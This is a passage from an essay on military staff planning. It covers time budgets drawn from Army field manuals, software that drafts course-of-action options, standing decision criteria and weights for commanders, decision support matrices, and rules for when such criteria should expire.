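The half-hour interview should be compared with the time saved by software that writes its options in under a minute. In FM 6-0, the U.S. Army tells headquarters to use no more than a third of the available time for their own planning and preparation and leave the rest to subordinate units. The U.S. Army article adds that the newer FM 5-0 proposes 30 percent of planning time for mission analysis and 20 percent for developing options. If the brigade has 24 hours and its headquarters spends its whole third on planning, it has about two hours and 24 minutes for mission analysis and one hour and 36 minutes for options. Software that does most of the work of developing options frees enough time for the interview, even after someone has checked the plans.

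A commander under fire has no time to spare. The Army's faster process for decisions during an operation skips the criteria, but The Lightning Press advises staffs to identify likely departures from the plan beforehand, and their options for each. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Planning Effectively* likewise teaches planners to speed up operations by anticipating decisions. Commanders could also prepare standing criteria in advance for a whole class of decisions, such as river crossings beside occupied towns.

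Small units already do something similar with tactics. DVIDS's *Planning in a Time Constrained Environment* describes companies that keep a few simple, rehearsed plays in their written procedures. When a new order comes, the company commander names the play, such as an advance with two platoons in front and one behind. The platoon leaders have an initial plan, know which three rehearsals to run, and adjust for the ground and the enemy. At higher levels, staffs prepare a decision support matrix, a list of conditions and responses for one operation. In one Army example, if the enemy crosses a certain line and a battalion is down to 60 percent of its combat power, the commander decides whether to send in the reserve.

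The ends, definitions and legal limits a commander has recorded for one river crossing will mostly suit the next, but the ranges and weights may not. The U.S. Army tells staffs that criteria change from mission to mission. One of its sample benchmarks, three hours for the enemy to reach a particular line, would be meaningless on another battlefield. Before using standing criteria, the officer can read out today's ranges and ask the commander to rank the swings across them by importance, which takes about a minute. An open question, such as "What is different about this town?", might have brought up the hospital.

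Standing criteria should also expire. Nobody seems to have set rules for this, but the Army's rules for a commander's critical information requirements, the facts a commander most needs to decide, offer a model. Under FM 6-0, these requirements are time-sensitive, belong to one operation and apply only to the commander who specified them. Standing criteria have to outlast a single operation, but they should lapse when a new commander takes over, who would otherwise inherit someone else's judgment of how heavily to weigh casualties. They should also lapse when a new order changes the purpose of the operations they cover, or when likely results fall far outside the recorded ranges.

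An expiration date on the weights would catch slower changes in the commander's views, but people can remove it. In March 2006 the U.S. Army issued *The Operations Process* as an interim manual with an expiration date, then removed the date two years later and made the manual permanent. A commander can renew old weights just as easily by signing them again, so it would be better to answer the swing questions again without seeing the old answers. The commander can keep either set of weights if both lead to the same choice of plans in past exercises. Otherwise, the staff should find out what changed before the next operation.

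The criteria may still fail to settle the choice of plan during a fight. The staff can then keep the goals and legal limits, set the weights aside, and show the commander a fast plan and a cautious one, with a written comparison of their expected casualties and hours.
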